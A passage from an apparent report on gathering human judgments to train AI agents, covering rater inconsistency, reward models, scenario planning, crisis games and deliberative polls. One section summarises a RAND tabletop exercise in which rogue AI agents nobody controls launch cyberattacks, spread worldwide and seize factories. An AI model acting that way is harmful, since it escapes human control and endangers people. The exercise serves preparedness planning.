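Most of these experiments judge written answers by how well they match behaviour. That makes sense when the goal is to forecast behaviour, but people can act against their own sound judgment. Those who kept £12.52 while a stranger received shocks may have believed throughout that they ought to pay. If so, the readers who said they would give up nearly everything mispredicted what people do but correctly judged what they should do. A developer who adjusted the readers' answers to match the behaviour would teach an agent to let a stranger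 suffer for about 63p a round.

There may be the same split in the quiz experiment. Of the 58 people who had the button, 78% pressed it, but only 57% of the observers who took a side thought they should. On average, the people with the button rated pressing it as slightly more wrong than right. Gold and colleagues suggest that many of them may have been weak-willed, or that having the power to decide changed their view of what they ought to do. The researchers had not asked the people with the button what they ought to do, for fear of hearing excuses, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

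Calm judgments on paper can also be unsound. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that people sometimes answer dilemmas in a way that makes them look good. A real situation can also bring up considerations nobody thought of beforehand. Participants who had to choose between shocking two volunteers and shocking one explained their choices by saying that the two had each other for company, or that it was someone else's turn to suffer. Unlike the temptation of £200, these are reasons, and people might have answered differently on paper if the story had included them.

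Researchers can try to tell the two cases apart by asking people about their decision afterwards, when they are no longer under pressure. If people wish they had acted as they said they would, the written judgment stands. If they would do the same again and can point to a fact that the vignette left out, the vignette was incomplete. This test is imperfect because people make excuses, but it is a fairer test of the written judgment than simply comparing it with behaviour.

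In the mouse experiment, students who had approved on paper of sacrificing one for many reported less doubt and less discomfort about their real-life decision. Since 84% of the students sacrificed the single mouse, this is what one would expect if their written answers reflected the standards by which they judged themselves. It could also mean that some people find all such choices easy.

Vignettes are therefore poor predictors of what people will do when they are tempted, frightened or rushed. A developer shouldn't rely on them to predict whether an official will overrule an agent that is saving the department money. Vignettes are better at predicting which facts will sway people who decide calmly from a written file.

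People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can help settle what an agent ought to do even when they don't match how people behave, because nobody wants the agent to copy people's weakness of will. The answers can show which considerations people think are relevant and roughly how they rank them, provided that raters accept the stated facts and that the pattern appears in more than one setting. Suppose raters want a copy of the agent to halt the refunds if it works in the tax office, but not if it is an outside auditor. Gold and colleagues found that a preference of this kind reversed between a scenario about a train and one about a game show, so the developer should check whether the raters' preference holds in a hospital or a bank before training on it. Exact thresholds, such as how many delayed refunds are too many, deserve less trust, since the share of people willing to push in the footbridge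 dilemma changed by as much as 60 percentage points when it was presented in virtual reality instead of on paper.

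## Asking the same people the same question again

A threshold such as "no more than ten thousand delayed refunds" is not much use if the rater who gave it would say one thousand next week. Surveys that question new people each time, as the Exxon Valdez surveys did, can miss these changes in a person's answer, so researchers have to question the same people again.

AI developers have more often checked whether raters agree with someone else than whether they repeat their own answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This selects people who judge as the researchers do, but it doesn't test whether they would give the same answer twice.

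Psychologists have run the second check on dilemmas like the trolley problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six stories in which killing one person would save five. They asked again six to eight days later, after renaming the characters to make the stories harder to recognise. Depending on the story, between 8% and 20% of people reversed their answer about whether someone should kill the one. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66, which is typical of questionnaires about morality, so people don't seem to have changed their answers because the stories were far-fetched.

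Some of these people might have changed their answers because they thought again and found a better one. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, looked for this and found that it could not easily explain the changes.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two related projects asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The task resembles rating AI responses, where people also choose between two options. In the larger of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 people signed up to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were generated at random, but six appeared twice in every session. The researchers kept swapping the patients' positions and reordering the facts to disguise the repeats.

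Three of the six pairs were easy, with more than 99% of answers favouring the same patient. The other three were contested, including this one:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Boerstler and colleagues defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that matched the choice they made more often. Someone who picks patient A 16 times out of 20 is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, but a person who decided all 20 answers by coin toss would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance.

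Among the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions, stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested ones. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and four facts per patient, stability was about 99% on the easy pairs and between 90% and 95% on the others.

Even if someone's stability is 86%, meaning they pick their usual patient that often, two of their answers chosen at random will conflict 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

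Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. For the pair in the table, people took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they gave a different one. Having many facts to compare wasn't enough to make people waver, since one easy pair differed on all five facts and still had a stability of 99%.

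The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients were in the chooser's judgment. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact, then added up the weights for each patient. On the contested pairs, choices were less stable when the two totals were closer (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43).

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs when two models were of the same person, and on 73.4% when they were of different people. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all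 of their sessions. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed a fixed rule, predictions from models of different sessions still matched on only 88.6% of pairs. About 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement within a person could therefore come from having so little data.

### How instability affects predictions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight facts about each patient. They analysed the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. These people were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out or failed the attention checks, yet they changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

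The project measured two kinds of stability. *Response stability* was the same measure as before. *Model stability* compared models of a person's different sessions, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A person can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who always weighs the facts the same way may still change their answer when the choice is close, and someone who gives the same answers to the six repeated pairs may weigh the facts differently in other pairs.

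Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure. This produced 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. Models trained on individuals' answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a language model trained on everybody's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

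Much of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual choice will still be wrong 14% of the time. A model can therefore make these errors without having learned the wrong values.

In three of four tests, prediction errors for people who were unstable on both measures became more common as time passed after the training session. Purely random answers would be as hard to predict the next day as a week later, so something about these people was changing. It could have been their priorities or their level of fatigue.

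The stable groups also came to rely more heavily, over the sessions, on the facts they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed or growing tired of reading about eight facts. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that a list of choices doesn't show which kind occurred.

### What a reward model learns from an unstable answer

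Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward that best fits how often a rater picks A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of times the rater picks A. If a rater picks A 86% of the time, the gap is ln(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.8. At 99%, which was typical of the easy kidney pairs, the gap is about 4.6.

The formula treats a predictable choice as a strong preference. Suppose a rater would pick A over B 99% of the time if they read every question, but they click at random on just over a quarter of them. They will pick A about 86% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 4.6 to 1.8 even though their view of A and B is the same.

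The formula also can't tell why someone wavers. Imagine that three people judge the same pair 20 times and each pick A ten times:

- Ana thinks the patients have equally good claims and picks on a whim.
- Ben strongly favours A but has stopped reading and clicks at random.
- Chloe picks B throughout the first week, thinks about it over the weekend, and picks A throughout the second.

The fitted gap is zero for all three. That is right for Ana, but Ben and Chloe both now favour A. A developer who kept the dates of the judgments could spot Chloe, and one who included some very easy pairs could probably spot Ben. But raters usually judge each pair only once, so the developer has one answer per pair from each rater and can't even tell that anyone is wavering.

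Pooling many raters' answers also hides disagreement between them. For the contested pair in the table, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, a gap of only 0.12, so a reward model would give the two patients nearly equal scores. But average stability on this pair was 86.4%, so most people had a clear usual choice but disagreed with each other about which patient to choose.

### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

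People are also inconsistent about AI responses in situations they know well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, these figures could easily be off by ten points or more, but the inconsistency led the researchers to test their models only on strong preferences.

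Some rating tasks are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two responses were gave highly consistent ratings when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay. They agreed much less with one another, especially about whether two responses had similar meanings. People may find it harder to judge consistently which response is better than how similar two responses are.

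Survey researchers have two main explanations for inconsistent answers. The first comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who showed in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly related from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of them had no opinion (a "non-attitude") and were answering to be cooperative.

The second is the constructed preference, which varies with the considerations that come to mind. A treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate, although they are the same treatment. In six studies with 719 people in total, *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that which of two actions people judged more moral could also depend on how the researchers asked.

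Asking again is a good way to catch non-attitudes, because guesses vary, but it can easily miss constructed preferences, because the same wording may bring the same considerations to mind both times. A description of the tax office that begins with families waiting for their refunds might lead a rater to choose B on Monday and again a month later. The same rater might choose A both times if the description began with the broken law. To detect this effect of wording, a developer has to change the description as well as ask again later.

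Besides repeating, rewording and reordering questions, Ghafouri and colleagues add a fourth check, asking about several items that involve the same value. They tried repetition on PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses, and found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, all about greetings, other small talk or plain facts, and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

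These labels depend on the researchers' own view of which topics people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody has real preferences about greetings, so they were bound to class inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The share of near-identical pairs in PRISM with conflicting scores is 20% in their main results, but about 55% in an appendix check that covers far more pairs.

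### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer dropped the least consistent people. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset designed to record disagreement as well as consensus, in which Americans scored how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. The analysis had three steps:

1. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A high ratio counted as inconsistent.
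2. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled the request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.
3. They repeated the draws using only the more consistent half of the raters, and compared the labels.

Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters also judged requests 13.2 points more harshly on the 100-point scale. Inconsistency therefore didn't average out, and a model trained on everybody's scores would be more permissive than one trained on the consistent half.

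The result is weaker evidence of unreliable raters than it appears, because the ratio in the first step does not compare two answers to the same question. A rater might give 10 to a question about deleting cookies and 95 to a request for help tracking an ex-partner's phone. Both concern privacy, so the rater's scores vary widely within the theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy request a 90 would count as consistent. The first rater is making a sensible distinction, and removing such people would make a model treat harmless questions as dangerous.

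In the appendix, 17 requests changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. Some of these changes may reflect how close the vote was, which is another reason for caution. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change many safety labels, but it doesn't show which labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

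### Psychiatrists with different standards

If raters were inconsistent because they lacked knowledge, experts should be more consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing the scoring guide. They then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

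They agreed poorly on all eight, with scores from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 is poor. They disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

The raters agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of what an AI system can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2. In 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response stated that it came from an AI system and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeking professional help.

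Jafari and colleagues did not ask the psychiatrists to score anything twice, so they did not measure stability. But a rater who applies such a simple rule would probably give the same scores again. The psychiatrists were interviewed after scoring and may have made their reasoning sound tidier than it was, but the rule fits the scores closely. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which corresponds to neither psychiatrist's standard. More ratings from the same people would not settle whether an AI system must disclose that it is an AI. The developer has to decide that and write the decision into the instructions.

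### Repeating, weighting and asking for reasons

The cheapest remedy is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They calculate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who is guessing but not to rank careful raters. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

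If the developer repeats mostly easy items, nearly everyone will look dependable, as they did on the easy kidney pairs. Easy repeats help identify people who aren't reading. To learn how far to trust the answers they most need, the developer can repeat difficult items too.

A second remedy gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts with several people's ratings of the same pairs and guesses the correct label for each pair. The method estimates how often each rater gives the correct label, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

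On one set of 10,461 comparisons, this raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and the researchers left those pairs out. A version of Llama 3 trained on the remaining pairs won 46.6% of comparisons on a benchmark of difficult requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. Dropping the answers raters felt least sure about instead gave 45.2%. With Qwen2.5 as the starting model, the score on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

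The method helps when raters differ mainly in care or skill, but it doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. It rates people as more reliable if they tend to agree with the labels that the group's answers support, so the strict psychiatrist's answers would probably get little weight. The problem is worse for a situation that nobody has experienced. If most raters picture the agents in the tax office as tireless clerks, the method will give less weight to the few who have thought about what copies of one agent might do.

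Developers can also let raters say that they have no opinion. This needs to be a separate option from "about the same". When Ana says the patients have equally good claims, her answer is evidence that the reward model's gap between them should be zero. If someone has no opinion because they have no idea how a tax office works, the developer should leave that answer out. Some raters will use the option to avoid thinking, so Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to track how often people choose it. If many people choose it for the same item, the description is probably unclear or the raters don't know enough to judge.

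Boerstler and colleagues add that a decision can be important even when the rater is indifferent. Which of two patients gets a kidney matters to the patients, even if the person choosing doesn't mind. A system trained on such answers should perhaps refer close cases to a human or draw lots, instead of always favouring the patient with the slightly higher score.

Asking for reasons is the only one of these remedies that could directly distinguish Ben from Chloe, and Keswani and colleagues think that choices alone will never be enough. But it takes more work, and people don't always know why they chose as they did. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rank the facts by importance, the rankings did not fully match the weights estimated from their choices. Having to give a reason may also push people towards whichever option is easier to defend. Reasons are most useful when they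 reveal a rule that the developer can check against the answers, as the strict psychiatrist's did.

### Whether filtering removes people who are thinking hard

A rater who gives every kidney to the patient who has waited longer will almost always give the same answer when asked again. A rater who also considers dependents, life expectancy and the chance of rejection will face more close calls and change their mind more often. A developer who keeps only the raters with stable answers may therefore keep those who ignore most of what they read.

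The kidney experiments give this objection some support. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and Keswani and colleagues found that people who relied on more of the facts gave less stable answers. They also found that answers were less stable on pairs people seemed to find difficult, but this evidence is partly circular because they estimated difficulty from each person's own choices. A person who clicks at random will appear to give every fact a weight near zero, which makes every pair look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found less stable answers on the difficult pairs.

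Other unstable raters were probably careless. In the larger project, people who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those who changed their answers to repeated pairs but kept the same overall priorities. A single cut-off for stability would treat these two groups alike.

Filtering raters only by their stability on easy pairs would be fairer. When almost everyone picks the same patient 99% of the time, a rater who keeps switching is probably not paying attention, rather than thinking hard. On difficult pairs, the developer should keep the rater and record the answer as uncertain. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person's preference shifts from one option to the other. If the developer deletes them, the reward model will learn only from obvious cases, and its output on a case like the tax office will be a guess.

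The developer could also show raters their two conflicting answers and ask which one they now stand by. Chloe could explain what changed her mind, and her later answer would deserve more weight, as it might if she had changed it after discussing the case with others. Ben would probably see that he had misread the question. If a rater still can't choose, the developer can record a tie, which the Bradley-Terry formula would correctly represent as a gap of zero.

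## Scenario planning and crisis games

Asking a question twice doesn't help if the rater overlooks the same fact both times. A contractor who wants the tax office agent to alert a human official may assume in both rounds that the official can check what the agent reports. Planners use scenarios and crisis games to uncover such assumptions. Governments have begun to use crisis games for strict cases, to prepare for AI systems that don't exist yet.

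### How scenario planning works

In scenario planning, a scenario is a short account of one way the future could develop from the present. Planners write several and don't claim that any of them will come true. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to military and policy planning in the 1950s. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought of scenarios as artificial case histories, for use when there are no real ones.

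A typical exercise has four steps:

1. The group chooses a decision it has to make.
2. It lists the driving forces, which are developments outside its control that could change how the decision turns out.
3. It picks the two forces that seem most important and most uncertain, imagines each at both extremes, and combines them into four contrasting futures.
4. It tests every option in every future.

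A hypothetical city is deciding whether AI agents should handle housing benefit claims. It can sign a ten-year contract and lay off its clerks, or run a two-year trial and keep them. Officials list the price of running agents, changes in benefit law, the number of competing suppliers, and how easily staff can check the agents' decisions. They judge the last two to be the most uncertain.

| Future | Ten-year contract | Two-year trial |
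|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, many suppliers | The city finds errors quickly but overpays for years while rivals cut prices | The city moves to a better supplier |
| Easy to check, one supplier | The fixed price protects the city | The supplier doubles its price at renewal |
| Hard to check, many suppliers | Wrong refusals continue for years before anyone notices | The clerks notice some wrong refusals, and the city tries another supplier |
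| Hard to check, one supplier | Only the supplier knows why the agents refused a claim, and nobody is left to process claims by hand | The city goes back to its clerks but can't reopen old refusals |

The last row adds a question missing from the officials' list, which is who keeps the records of why agents refused claims. The city can demand copies under either contract, even without knowing which future is most likely.

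The table also contains hypothetical judgments, such as whether overpaying for years is worse than losing the records, and another group might judge differently. The choice of forces matters too, because officials who had picked benefit law and prices might never have thought about records. A Treasurers Roundtable (2021) presentation on foresight quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. One remedy is to bring in people who would think of different things. In a workshop guide from CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, the coordinator splits participants into four groups, each with as wide a mix of backgrounds as possible, and gives each group one scenario.

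### Who writes the scenarios

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. In 20% of the papers, people without a professional background in the technology wrote the scenarios without experts, and in 27% they wrote them with experts. In another 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them.

The review also graded how much say participants had. In 21 papers the researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rank options. In 13, participants could alter what the researchers had written, and in 17 they helped to create the scenarios. They had real authority over the process and its outcome in only five. The remaining three papers involved no participants.

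The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value. AI developers want to learn the same from raters, but participants tended to have the least say in the papers with this aim. In 19 of the 21 papers where participants were only consulted, experts alone wrote the scenarios. Someone who ranks four futures can say which is worst, but has little chance to say that the important one is missing. For example, a housing-benefit claimant might point out that the agents send refusal letters to an address from which the family has already been evicted, which an official in the city's IT department might not think of.

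### What imagining a future does to its probability

People tend to think an event is more likely after they have imagined it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner better chances than the other group did (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

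Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Scenarios may therefore lead people to overestimate dangers that are easy to imagine, such as rogue robots, and underestimate those that are harder to imagine, such as slow errors in a database.

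Adding detail to scenarios can also make people's probability judgments inconsistent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, put some of the experts through a scenario exercise. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, the experts first judged how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the question into detailed paths involving separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

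For example, suppose an official gives the city's contract a 20% chance of being cancelled and an 80% chance of continuing. The official is then asked about four separate ways the contract could end (a data breach, a court ruling, a budget crisis or a strike), finds each one believable, and gives each 10%. Cancellation now has 40%, which brings the total to 120%. Scaling the total back to 100% puts cancellation at 33%, although the official has learned nothing new about the contract.

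The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and see the case for opposing outcomes, were usually better forecasters than the hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. But the exercise harmed the foxes' judgments most. Their probabilities added up to 2.09, and after they scaled them back to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs did not become more open-minded. This fits an earlier finding in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

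Training in scenario methods can improve forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in either scenario methods or probability, or to no training. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

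Scenario training improved forecasts slightly, and probability training improved them slightly more. Among people who worked alone, first-week forecasts scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, where lower is better. The scenario course also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1, so the warnings may have helped more than imagining scenarios did. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened before, which is hard to do for a strict case. The tournament tested only whether people could predict what would happen, not whether they could judge how good or bad it would be.

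### How a crisis game differs

In a crisis game, each player takes a role and has to act inside the scenario. A facilitator tells the players about events, and they must agree on a response before the next event arrives. A *tabletop exercise* is a crisis game that people play by talking around a table, with no headset or computer simulation.

In a game about the city, one player might be the mayor, another the head of the benefits office and a third the supplier. The facilitator announces that the agents refused 4,000 claims overnight. If the mayor suspends the agents, families then queue outside an office with no staff, and if the mayor leaves them running, a newspaper reports an eviction. The supplier meanwhile threatens to sue. A rater responding to a written description could have recommended suspension without having to deal with the queue or the threatened lawsuit.

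In many games, the organisers restrict these consequences by writing the second event in advance, so that they can compare groups facing the same situation. The players then never find out what their own decision would have led to.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a game of this kind with 214 people from universities, the military, intelligence services and government, in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The game had two moves:

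1. Each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. At random, the researchers described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained.
2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired, causing casualties among the militia. The team then planned a response to China, which at random either wanted to escalate or wanted to keep things as they were.

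The teams reacted to China's attitude, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on their choices. This looks like a failed scope test, since an accurate weapon seems easier to justify using than an inaccurate one. With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results provide little evidence of how accurate these experts think an AI weapon should be before an officer may use it.

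Teams were somewhat consistent from one move to the next. Of those that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had tried to calm the situation. But teams faced different questions in each move of the same game, so this doesn't show whether a team would repeat its decision in a new session.

The researchers then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of six. In each simulation, a single model wrote the whole discussion and chose the team's actions. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates the researchers could not distinguish from the human teams', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But this count treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to choose firing at Chinese vessels.

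The simulated discussions were much less human. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them disagree. Describing all six players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. A developer who replaced people with these models would lose the disagreement between players, which is a major reason to hold a game.

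*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students at US universities in four simulated crises. The models received the students' briefing material and lists of possible actions. They picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each list had three to six actions, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

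Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of crises, because the wildfire, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. A larger problem is that the comparison seems to rest on one group of students for each country or organisation, so nobody knows how often a second group would have matched the first. If two groups would agree only 30% of the time, the models were about as good a guide as another group of students would have been.

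*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) goes further and leaves people out altogether. Three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other, with both sides moving simultaneously. The results are evidence of how models behave, but they don't show what people would want from them.

### AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026

RAND, a US research organisation, has published several exercises about AI systems more capable than today's. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 people in total, including current and former government officials. Players played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the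 scenario, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that they are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

The players wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but they needed its help to contain the agents if the agents were acting alone. So they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also asked for better ways to trace an attack, although the exercise's design partly prompted this request, since the organisers had hidden the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss it.

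All four groups proposed responses that depended on coordinating with companies and other countries. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to do this. Organisers who run a game only once will probably miss many such problems. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a given problem, the chance that at least one of four groups will notice it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. With ten groups it is 94%.

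Playing a role can bring up considerations that a neutral reader might overlook. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' government had funded the model's developer, so restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand.

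One session can be enough to make useful discoveries like these. Once somebody points out that the telephones may not work, anyone can see that it matters. A group's verdict needs more evidence, because another group might reach a different one. In two of the four robot sessions, players disagreed, without settling the question, about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Smith and colleagues compiled their findings from notes of the discussions. They report no private votes and no second session with the same people, so the exercise can't show how stable anyone's view was.

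Running more sessions makes a list of concerns more complete. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions, with 119 people, of a game about an accidentally released virus that AI had helped to create. Players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government can learn from this what experienced people ask for under pressure, but not whether surveillance would work better than the alternatives.

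To measure repeatability, organisers could draw 20 groups at random from the same pool, have every player vote privately before and after the discussion, and invite some players back months later. Lamparth and colleagues ran a study with 48 teams, so this is feasible, but it costs much more than asking contractors to compare two paragraphs.

### What could enter training

A developer can turn the considerations that players raise into test cases. For example, the problem of compromised networks also applies to the tax office, where the copy that discovers the overpayments may have to alert the human official through a message system that the other 9,999 copies run. The developer can write versions with and without a separate telephone line and see whether the agent behaves differently. New raters can then judge the agent's responses, and the developer can use those judgments in training if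 they pass the checks for stability and scope. Players' questions also show which facts a vignette must state, such as whether anyone can still process refunds by hand.

Players' decisions make poor training labels. A player representing the finance ministry defends the ministry's interests and may privately disagree. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the president gave the teams three priorities, beginning with the lives of US service members, so their choices partly reflect those orders. A decision that 12 people reach together is also one judgment, not 12 independent ones, and it may be mostly the most senior person's if that person spoke first.

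## Citizen panels on AI agents and AI policy

In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Participants speak for themselves and answer separately, unlike players in a crisis game, who speak for a ministry or a company and reach one decision as a team. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Later events cannot confirm judgments about what an AI agent ought to do, but a deliberative poll is a rough test of them.

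### How the polls work

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, now runs many of its polls by video. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe the procedure:

1. A polling firm recruits people who are representative of the population. They rate a list of proposals from 0 to 10, or say that they have no opinion.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
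3. Software assigns them at random to groups of roughly ten. It limits each turn to 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants rate the proposals again.

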